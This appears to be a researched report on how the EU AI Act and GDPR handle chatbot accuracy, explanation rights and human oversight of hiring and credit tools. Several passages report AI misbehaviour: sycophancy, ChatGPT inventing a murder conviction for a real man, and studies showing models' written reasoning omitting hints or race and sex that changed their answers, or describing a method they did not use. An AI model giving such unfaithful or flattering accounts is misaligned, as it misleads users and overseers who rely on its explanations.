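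Better accuracy can let more errors through. Li, Yi and Chen (2026) argue in *Accuracy paradox* that people trust a system more blindly the more authoritative it sounds. As a hypothetical example, suppose a tool is wrong about 1,000 of 10,000 applicants and a wary recruiter catches 80% of the mistakes, leaving 200. An improved version is wrong about only 300, but if the recruiter now trusts it and catches just 10%, 270 remain. Whether more errors get through in practice depends on how far the recruiter's vigilance drops.

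Li and colleagues also object that rules centred on accuracy miss sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. A chatbot can reinforce someone's mistaken view through emphasis and reassurance without stating anything false, which no accuracy score would detect. They don't oppose making models more accurate, but want regulators to add other safeguards, such as having models express uncertainty.

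### Wrong answers from ordinary chatbots

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and a general chatbot usually isn't one when someone asks it about a drug dose, a notice period or the deadline for registering to vote. A chatbot intended to diagnose patients may be high-risk as a regulated medical device, and AI that assists judges is on the Annex III list of high-risk uses. But the European Commission lists ordinary chatbots among the systems with transparency duties, and the high-risk rules set no standard for how often their answers must be right.

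Voting information is a useful test because answers can be checked against official sources, and several groups tested chatbots before the American midterm elections of November 2026. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the research organisation the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models in June on ordinary voters' questions about ten states, with web search switched on. In English, 29% of the answers were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. That includes 12% that were outdated or inaccurate and could have misled voters enough to affect their ability to vote. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for election day. GPT-5.5 did best: 89% of its answers were accurate and complete, compared with 61% for Muse Spark.

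In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%, and the share of outdated or inaccurate ones rose from 12% to 18%. De la Fuente and colleagues expect similar gaps in other languages. If so, an average measured in English would overstate a chatbot's reliability for much of the EU, which has 24 official languages.

The models handled misleading questions much better. When a question contained a false claim about an election, no model endorsed the claim more than 4% of the time. The researchers also picked states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and asked each question only once, so the error rates may be higher than a typical voter would see.

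Voters may also have seen different answers from the ones in the test. De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the consumer apps' election safeguards. They had to question Muse Spark by hand, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others. They collected all the answers in mid-June, and developers may have changed how their chatbots handled election questions before November.

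A test by the company Forum AI, published in May, found factual errors more often. Nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude was one of the four, asked to review the underlying data. The two results aren't directly comparable because the questions and the definitions of an error differed, and a long answer has more chances to contain a mistake than a short one.

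Some of these errors come from outdated information rather than hallucination. In the June test, 20% of the English answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on information from past elections. A model that repeats old deadlines needs fresher sources and one that invents them needs training to express uncertainty, but either error can make a voter turn up too late.

### Invented facts about real people

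Data protection law offers some help when a false statement is about an identifiable person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, and whoever is responsible for the data must correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. The privacy group noyb has used this principle against OpenAI twice.

In April 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that noyb had complained to the Austrian regulator about ChatGPT's hallucinations. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the law professor Théodore Christakis writes that the model had given a wrong birth date for a public figure, presumably Schrems. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could prevent the error only by blocking all information about that person, which would infringe the public's right to be informed. Unlike a conventional database, a language model has no birth date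 field that someone can correct.

The other complaint concerned a far more damaging invention. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence, as Fortune (2025) reported. In March 2025, noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model.

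OpenAI answered that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, which it had since improved with online search. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports noyb's own observation that the false story stopped appearing after an update. That helped Holmen, but ChatGPT may still invent a biography for someone who has little written about them online.

Holmen's complaint was still pending about 20 months after it was filed, according to noyb's case page. By June 2025, the Irish Data Protection Commission had taken the lead because OpenAI's European office is in Dublin. In the complaint, noyb (2025) had argued against this, calling the office "probably just a pro forma office" and accusing the Irish regulator of protecting companies through inaction.

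Other attempts to enforce the GDPR against ChatGPT have achieved little in court. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, mainly over the legal basis for its training data, transparency and missing age checks. A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, but it had not yet published its reasons, and an appeal was possible. By then, no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Informal pressure worked better. Within weeks of a temporary Italian ban in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training.

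Regulators also disagree about what the accuracy principle requires of a language model. Hamburg's data protection authority holds that a model contains no personal data, only numbers derived from text, so people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's outputs but not over the model itself. Critics reply that if a model can produce someone's birth date, it must contain that date in some form. Britain's regulator, applying UK law, says the accuracy required depends on the tool's purpose, so a tool for writing fiction may invent things but one that supplies facts may not.

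Christakis favours focusing on outputs, since a provider can filter false claims about a named person without retraining the model. This may be the fastest remedy for someone in Holmen's position, but a filter works only after somebody has noticed the falsehood, and people rarely see what a chatbot tells strangers about them.

The GDPR's accuracy principle protects the person whom a false statement describes, not the person who relies on it. It doesn't cover a wrong drug dose or voter registration deadline, because neither is personal data. Other law sometimes protects people who rely on such errors. In a case that Li and colleagues cite, Air Canada had to honour its chatbot's mistaken promise that a passenger could claim a discount after flying. That passenger had a contract with the company behind the chatbot and a sum of money to claim. Someone who misses the chance to vote or takes the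 wrong dose on a general chatbot's advice has to rely on liability law and prove that the answer caused the harm.

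## Opacity and the duties to inform and explain

A loan applicant can dispute a wrong credit score only if she knows that the bank used one and what it was based on. The bank may never have mentioned that it uses AI. The company that built the scoring model may treat how it works as a trade secret. Or even the model's developers may be unable to say why it gave her 570 points and not 600, because it combines so many patterns.

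These kinds of opacity need different remedies. A one-line notice is enough to reveal that a bank uses AI, and a court can order a company to disclose a secret, but neither helps when nobody knows the reason for a score.

### Who learns what

Much of the information the Act requires goes to regulators and business customers. The dates below are for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, except in the row on Article 50, which also covers other systems.

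| Article | What the company must provide | Who receives it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Technical documentation showing that the system meets the requirements | Authorities and outside assessors | December 2027 |
| 12 | Automatic logs of relevant events | Mainly the deployer | December 2027 |
| 13 | Instructions for use | Deployers | December 2027 |
| 26 | Notice that a high-risk system is in use | Workers, their representatives and the people it helps to judge | December 2027 |
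| 50 | Disclosure of chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition; marking of AI-made content | Users and the public | August 2026 |
| 86 | An explanation of an individual decision, on request | The person affected | August 2026, at least formally |

Articles 11 and 12 help authorities get past secrecy. The technical documentation must contain what they need to assess compliance, "in a clear and comprehensive form". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the 2026 amendment extends the option of a simplified version to firms with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover of up to €150 million. These probably include many makers of hiring tools.

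The logs may leave out important details of individual decisions. The amended text reproduced by Eduverse requires them to make it possible to spot risks and monitor the system. For facial recognition and other remote biometric identification, Article 12 lists minimum contents, such as the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. It sets no such minimum for credit scoring, so a log might record that the system scored an applicant at 14:02 without recording the data it used.

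Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. But according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A provider could read this as permission to sell a system that has no such ability, while a regulator could respond that a deployer such as a bank can't interpret a number without an explanation. The article doesn't set a minimum level of explainability that would settle the disagreement.

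Article 50 mainly covers cases where people don't realise they are dealing with AI. Providers must design chatbots so that users know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. They must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a way that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when using emotion recognition on them. Providers of older generators had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets these duties.

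Article 50 does not require companies to give reasons for their decisions. If a bank takes loan applications through a chatbot, a rejected applicant will learn under Article 50 that she was dealing with a chatbot, but not why the bank turned her down.

### A refused loan, step by step

Suppose a woman applies for a loan on a bank's website in January 2028. The bank buys her credit score from an agency and refuses her the loan.

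According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a bank must tell a loan applicant that she is subject to a high-risk system, even if the system only assists an employee who makes the decision. An employer that monitors its staff with such a system must tell them and their representatives before the monitoring starts. The article doesn't specify what the notice to a loan applicant must contain or when the bank must give it. Under Recital 93, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the notice should cover the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation.

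The applicant then has to ask for the explanation herself. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people have this right when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers every area in Annex III except critical infrastructure, but not AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

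*The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025) is a consumer manual that the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center wrote for Austria's social affairs ministry. It advises the applicant to write to the bank, describe the decision and how it affects her, and request the main reasons, the data used, the weight of each criterion and the extent of any human review. The Act sets no deadline for an answer, so the manual suggests one month, as under the GDPR. It also recommends invoking both laws in the same letter.

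### Asking the bank or the agency

Someone refused a loan because of a credit score may struggle to find out why, since the bank may reply that it knows only the score and the credit agency may reply that it didn't make the decision. A German woman, called OQ in the court papers, ran into this problem after a lender refused her a loan because of negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

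The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe OQ no such information, and the lender couldn't supply it. In December 2023 the CJEU (2023), the EU's Court of Justice, closed this gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

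Our applicant can therefore ask the bank which agency it used and send her GDPR request to that agency. She may be able to use Article 86 against the agency too. No court has confirmed this, but the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center argues in its companion manual for companies that she probably can, because the agency deploys the scoring system and the bank uses the agency's score to prepare its decision.

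### What the answer must contain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. The credit agency told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it provided suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

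An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it gave to each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that the agency's answer could be checked. The CJEU held instead that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step counts as an explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. Even if its model is complicated, the agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

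The CJEU also ruled that a company invoking a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant gets to see. It held that Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

If our applicant gets a proper answer, she can correct wrong data. If the GDPR allows the automated decision, she is generally entitled to give her view, contest the decision and have a person review it. She can also complain to a regulator. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles her only to an explanation, not to a new decision.

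These rights can take years to enforce. OQ complained in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled more than five years later. CK won a binding judgment in October 2019, but the agency gave her nothing further, and in 2025 she was still trying to enforce the judgment. The Research Institute's business manual cites studies showing that companies often ignore requests for information or answer them inadequately.

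### What Article 86 adds

Article 86's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) argues that it therefore adds little to the GDPR. That is largely true of credit scores since the SCHUFA ruling, but less so of hiring. If a recruiter reads the applications and uses a ranking as one aid among several, the decision is not solely automated, so the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR.

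Article 86 can cover that case, but it is unclear how much the ranking must influence the decision. The article applies to a decision made "on the basis of" the output, while Recital 171, quoted on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* page, refers to a decision based "mainly" on it. An employer could cite the recital's stricter wording and argue that its recruiter relied mainly on the interview.

The start date is also open to dispute. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the 2026 amendment postponed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III uses as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. Until then, a bank can argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk.

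The transitional exemption for unchanged older systems covers their "operators", which the Act defines to include deployers. If courts take this literally, a bank that keeps an unchanged scoring system from 2027 will owe no explanation under Article 86 in 2030. The GDPR has no such exemption, so it will remain the more useful law for many applicants.

### Do explanations match what the model did?

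Both laws assume that someone can find out why the system produced its output. This is easy with a simple points table, because anyone can add up the points. For more complex models, companies often use software that estimates how much each input mattered. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, alter the applicant's data many times and measure how the output changes. LIME then fits a simple formula to the results for similar applications. SHAP takes the gap between her score and the average score, and assigns part of it to each input, such as her income or debts.

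These estimates can be wrong, and a dishonest company can manipulate them. For *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues deliberately built discriminatory models, including one that judged German loan applications by the applicant's sex. The altered applications that LIME and SHAP create often look unlike real ones, so the models could detect them and judge them on a harmless detail instead. LIME, and less reliably SHAP, then presented that detail as the main reason for decisions about real people.

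Honest companies face a different problem because explanation methods often give conflicting results. Most of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) had encountered this at work. A bank with two conflicting explanations could send the applicant whichever one looks better.

Language models seem to offer an easier solution because they can write out their reasoning, but that reasoning can omit things that changed their answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so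 in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was typically longer than reasoning that included it, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more honest.

A model can also describe a method it didn't use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the sum, while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

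These experiments used exam questions and arithmetic, and newer models may do better. But the hiring audit by Karvonen and Marks found the same problem in a use the Act lists as high-risk. Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex as a factor, even when one of them had changed the decision. An employer that pasted such reasoning into its reply to an applicant would give a clear explanation that left out what had changed the result.

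### What a truthful explanation could contain

A bank can still make true statements about a model that nobody fully understands, because it can run the model again with different data. Suppose the bank lends to people with at least 600 points and our applicant has 570. The agency changes one detail at a time and gets these results:

| Change to her data | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| €600 more monthly income | 600 | Approved |
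| One missed payment fewer | 610 | Approved |
| Two more years in her job | 590 | Refused |
| An address in the next district | 605 | Approved |

Each row describes how the system behaves, whatever happens inside it. These results could make up an accurate answer when combined with a list of the data used and a description of what the bank's employee did with the score. The results also fit the CJEU's suggestion that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. A language model may answer differently each time, so the company would have to repeat each test and report how often the result changed.

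This method also has limits. Changing only the income can create an unrealistic applicant, for example one who earns far more but has the same savings, and the model may give odd results for such cases. The company also chooses which changes to report. It could truthfully write that €600 more income would have been enough without adding that a different address would have been too. Under the CJEU's ruling, the applicant must be able to understand that the agency used her address, but the ruling doesn't clearly require a list of every change that would have got her the loan.

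### Reasons that a person can contest

Defenders of the right to an explanation can reply that the law doesn't need a full account of the model. Nobody expects a full account of how a human loan officer's brain reached a decision, and the officer's stated reasons may also be incomplete. On this view, the applicant needs reasons that she can check and that the bank has to stand by. The CJEU's reasoning partly supports this, since it treats the explanation as a means of contesting the decision.

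The reply is convincing when the error is in the data or in a stated rule. If the bank's letter mentions a missed payment and she has never missed one, she can prove the mistake without knowing anything about the model. She can also object to a factor that has nothing to do with repaying a loan.

It is much weaker when the stated reason is not the one that mattered. If an applicant's name lowered her ranking but the employer blames a lack of experience, she may successfully dispute the claim about her experience and still be rejected for the next job. A false reason doesn't meet the legal standard, because the CJEU requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", but the applicant has little chance of detecting one. CK could tell that something was wrong because she was refused despite a very good rating. A plausible false reason would have given her no such clue. *The Right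 to Explanation* (2025) likewise counts weak enforceability among Article 86's structural flaws.

Companies could avoid much of the problem by using simpler models for decisions like these, though the Act leaves that choice to the provider. A points table, for example, may predict loan defaults slightly less well, but it lets the bank explain every refusal exactly.

With a more complex model, an authority can test the stated reason by having the company rerun the same application with only the address or the name changed. That works only if the company has kept the original data and the same version of the model. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and banks must store them with their other regulatory records. But Article 12 doesn't expressly require credit-scoring logs to include the original data or the model version.

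## Human oversight and whether people correct the system

The legislature expected some risks to remain even after a provider has examined its data, tested its system and written clear instructions. Article 14 of the Act therefore requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. With the CV ranker, the overseer will usually be a recruiter, who has to notice when a score is wrong and overrule it.

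The best-known obstacle is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. It can lead a recruiter to accept a wrong score, or to miss a problem because the software didn't flag it.

### Who has to do what

The provider makes oversight possible and the deployer carries it out. The amended text that Eduverse reproduces requires the provider to build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to take, or both. Article 14 lists what the overseer must be able to do. The other two columns give examples of how the companies might meet these duties.

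| What the overseer must be able to do | What the CV company could provide | What the supermarket could do |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and spot anomalies | A list of known weak points, such as foreign diplomas | Train recruiters to check those CVs |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A screen that asks for the recruiter's own view before showing the score | Tell recruiters about the tool's past mistakes |
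| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a score of 70 means | Check that recruiters understand it |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A control for moving an applicant up or down | Let recruiters use it without asking a manager |
| Stop the system safely | A way to switch off the ranking without losing applications | Decide who may do so |

Article 26 requires the supermarket to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

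Neither article specifies how long a review should take or how many errors an overseer should catch. The Act is more specific about facial recognition and other remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply to police, migration, border and asylum authorities if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. According to VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), a forthcoming European standard, EN 18229-1, will offer methods for turning the oversight duties into engineering and management measures.

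The Act mentions automation bias by name, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of this bias, but a recruiter can be fully aware of it and still follow a bad ranking.

The 2026 amendment weakened the related duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers of all AI systems previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, but now they only have to support their staff's learning, without guaranteeing any level of literacy. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on companies, particularly smaller ones. But the amendment kept the stricter wording of Article 26, so the supermarket could not use the weaker literacy duty to excuse an untrained overseer of a high-risk system.

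### Professionals who knew that the AI could discriminate

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory system. The researchers, from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, first recruited 528 members of the public in Germany and Italy as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back.

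The team then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" models ignored both traits.

Finally, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. They also told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

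The professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the generic, discriminatory one. They followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But this weak influence was enough to change which groups they favoured. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians.

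Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair AI partly to pick the kind of applicant they already preferred. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

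The stakes were only a few euros, and comparing short profiles is simpler than reading CVs. But the warning did not prevent the shift against women, even though it was probably more explicit than what most recruiters will get. This is fairly strong evidence that awareness alone is not enough.

### Participants who copied the AI's bias

In a second experiment, participants agreed with the machine much more closely. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited people online in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations. The analysis covers 528 participants and 1,526 hiring scenarios. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable and was included to check whether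 participants were paying attention.

Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants showed no significant racial preference. For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner, participants without AI had an estimated 49% chance of picking more White than non-White candidates. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-White ones. When the researchers gave the AI milder biases, based on tests of three real language models, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations.

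Participants' low opinion of the AI's recommendations did little to stop them from following them. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. Some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status, similar to those used in workplace bias training. They tended to choose candidates who went against the stereotype up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

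Several differences could explain why these participants followed the AI more closely than the European professionals did. Most were not experienced recruiters, nobody had told them that the AI might discriminate, and they were under time pressure. The candidates were also equally qualified, so participants could use the AI's advice to break a tie without choosing a worse candidate. The experiment therefore shows that biased advice can influence choices between equally qualified candidates, but not that people would follow it when it favors someone obviously unsuitable.

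### A job portal where recruiters improved the result

The most encouraging evidence comes from real recruitment in Denmark. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at the job portal Jobindex handled over 27 months. An AI system suggested 100 candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters could consult the list or skip it, and also search a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves.

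Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means parity.

| Who selected the candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI alone (its top suggestions) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters, from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list and searched for themselves | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.85 |

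Recruiters who picked from the AI's list reduced its imbalance, and those who also searched themselves reduced it further. These recruiters had advantages that participants in the other experiments lacked: they viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy on average and contacted 23 people, they could find candidates the AI had missed, and the portal hid names, photos and gender.

But the recruiters chose when to use the list, so differences between the vacancies may explain part of the improvement. The ratio also doesn't measure who was best for the job, and it can vary with the occupations advertised. One of the two researchers works for Jobindex. Still, the study covers thousands of real vacancies and shows that human review can reduce an AI system's bias in practice.

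### What separates success from failure

The Danish recruiters had time and a source of information other than the AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A recruiter who can accept a score with one click but has to fill in a form for every override faces the same temptation to leave mistakes uncorrected. When a system acts faster than a person can follow, nobody has time for this kind of review.

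Forming an opinion before seeing the machine's probably also helps. In an experiment described in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification themselves before receiving advice. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. These rates are low, but the experiment did not test whether answering first was the reason.

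Overseers also need to know where a system tends to fail, and a general explanation of its output may not tell them. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes a study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of software. They chose less accurately when the software gave a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation. For a recruiter using the CV tool, a warning that it often misreads foreign diplomas would be more useful than a list of reasons for each score.

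Letting staff override a system achieves little if managers discourage them from doing so. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Article 26 requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to have the necessary authority, which an employer would struggle to show if its managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

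Incentives can defeat oversight even when staff can intervene. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and produced debt notices. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many approved them without a proper check.

Overriding a system more often can lead to worse decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who apparently made more exceptions to a job test's recommendations hired worse employees on average. An authority therefore can't judge oversight by counting overrides. Few overrides could mean that the tool is good or that nobody is checking it, and many could mean that recruiters are alert or that they are following their own prejudices.

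### Three hundred CVs in two hours

Suppose 300 people apply to the supermarket, the CV tool ranks them, and a recruiter has two hours to choose 20 for interview. If she looks at every CV, she has 24 seconds for each. The participants who copied the AI's bias in the American experiment had 48 seconds. In her 24 seconds, she can see whether someone has a forklift licence, but she can hardly judge whether the tool has weighed ten years of work fairly.

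She could use the time differently. In the first hour, she reads the top 20 CVs for three minutes each. In the second, she reads 20 CVs drawn at random from the other 280, before looking at their scores. Assume that she recognises a wrongly rejected applicant when she reads the CV:

| Applicants the tool wrongly rejected | Chance that her sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 40 of 280 | 96% |
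| 8 of 280 | 45% |

The sample will probably show her if the tool is failing badly, but it will help few of the applicants who were wrongly rejected. If there are eight of them, she will find fewer than one on average, and she leaves 260 CVs unread. The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, which fairly describes what happens to those 260 applicants.

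An employee who oversees a supermarket's CV-ranking tool can respond to its mistakes only as far as the tool's design and her employer allow. Punzi and colleagues suggest asking whether overseers can correct misread CVs and adjust rankings in general, or only in exceptional cases defined in advance. If she finds several good applicants in the sample she checks, she should stop relying on the ranking for that vacancy, and the supermarket would have to pay for more hours of reading.

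Twenty CVs are also far too few to show that the tool marks down a particular group. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns over days or weeks and then change the system. If the supermarket pooled such samples from 50 vacancies, it would have 1,000 CVs. Even at the lower error rate, about 29 would be from wrongly rejected applicants, which might be enough to show that many had foreign diplomas. The CV company could then fix the fault for everyone.

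### The case for oversight as a legal safeguard

There are good legal reasons to require a human overseer even if that person catches few errors. *Better Together* connects oversight with accountability, empathy and non-discrimination. Someone at the supermarket must have the authority to reverse a score, so the company can't truthfully tell an applicant that the computer's decision is final.

Oversight is also likely to work better when an applicant contests a decision, though this helps only those who complain. A recruiter reviewing one disputed rejection has time to read the file, a reason to suspect a mistake, and information from the applicant that the tool lacked. If the applicant points out that the tool counted five years of experience as one, the recruiter can confirm it in a minute.

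Poorly designed oversight can turn the overseer into someone to blame. Gaube and colleagues warn that it can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. The recruiter with 24 seconds per CV is in that position. Article 26 gives her some protection, because the duty to provide "necessary support" is hard to reconcile with a schedule that makes real review impossible. No authority or court has yet ruled on this.

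*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article in The Parliament Magazine, proposes a more direct remedy. It describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. British child welfare experts, however, did correct wrong advice, so neither result can be assumed. The supermarket could run such a test cheaply by giving its recruiters 20 practice CVs with deliberately wrong scores and counting how many they correct. Article 14 does not expressly require this, but an authority could reasonably ask for such evidence because it requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively".

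## How a provider shows that a system complies

A recruiter can correct a CV tool only as far as its design allows, so much depends on the checks the provider makes before selling it. From December 2027, the CV company will have to complete these steps before it launches a new tool:

| Step | Article | What the CV company does |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Identifies and reduces risks throughout the tool's life |
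| Quality management | 17 | Sets out in writing how it designs, tests and monitors the tool |
| Technical file | 11 | Compiles the evidence that the tool meets the requirements |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Checks the tool and its own procedures against the Act |
| Declaration and CE mark | 47 and 48 | Signs a statement that the tool complies, and marks it |
| Registration | 49 | Enters itself and the tool in an EU database |

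### From design to the CE mark

Under Article 9, the CV company must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that its tool poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must evaluate these risks for intended use and foreseeable misuse, then address them. It must repeat this work as data come in from customers, and consider whether the tool could harm minors or other vulnerable groups.

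Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for the company's work. It lists thirteen matters, including design, testing, data, record-keeping and the responsibilities of managers and staff. The CV company might specify who may release a new version and which tests it must pass. The European Union's 2026 amendment lets independent small and medium-sized firms meet some elements in a simplified way, which only microenterprises could do before. Their procedures must still be rigorous enough to make their systems comply.

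The technical file describes the tool's design, data, tests and limits. It also lists the standards the company applied and contains a plan for monitoring the tool after sale. The company must keep the file for ten years after the tool reaches the market.

In the conformity assessment, the company checks that its quality system meets Article 17, that the file shows the tool meets the requirements, and that its design process matched the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the tool's compliance, and adds the CE mark also used on toys and kettles. For software, the mark can be digital. The company also registers in a public, searchable database, although police and migration systems go into a closed section.

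No authority ever has to approve the CV tool. The CE mark means only that the company has declared its own product compliant, and customers who know the mark from products such as kettles may not realise this.

### Who carries out the assessment

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas must assess their own systems. This procedure does not involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to carry out conformity assessments. The CV company may still pay an outside auditor, but Article 43 gives the audit no special status.

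Biometrics is the exception. A provider of facial recognition may assess its own compliance only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or "common specifications" that the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise, a notified body must examine the provider's quality system and technical file. The notified body can inspect the training data, run its own tests and, as a last resort, demand access to the model. If the system is for police or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Harmonised standards don't yet cover most of the requirements, so a facial recognition company could not currently rely on self-assessment.

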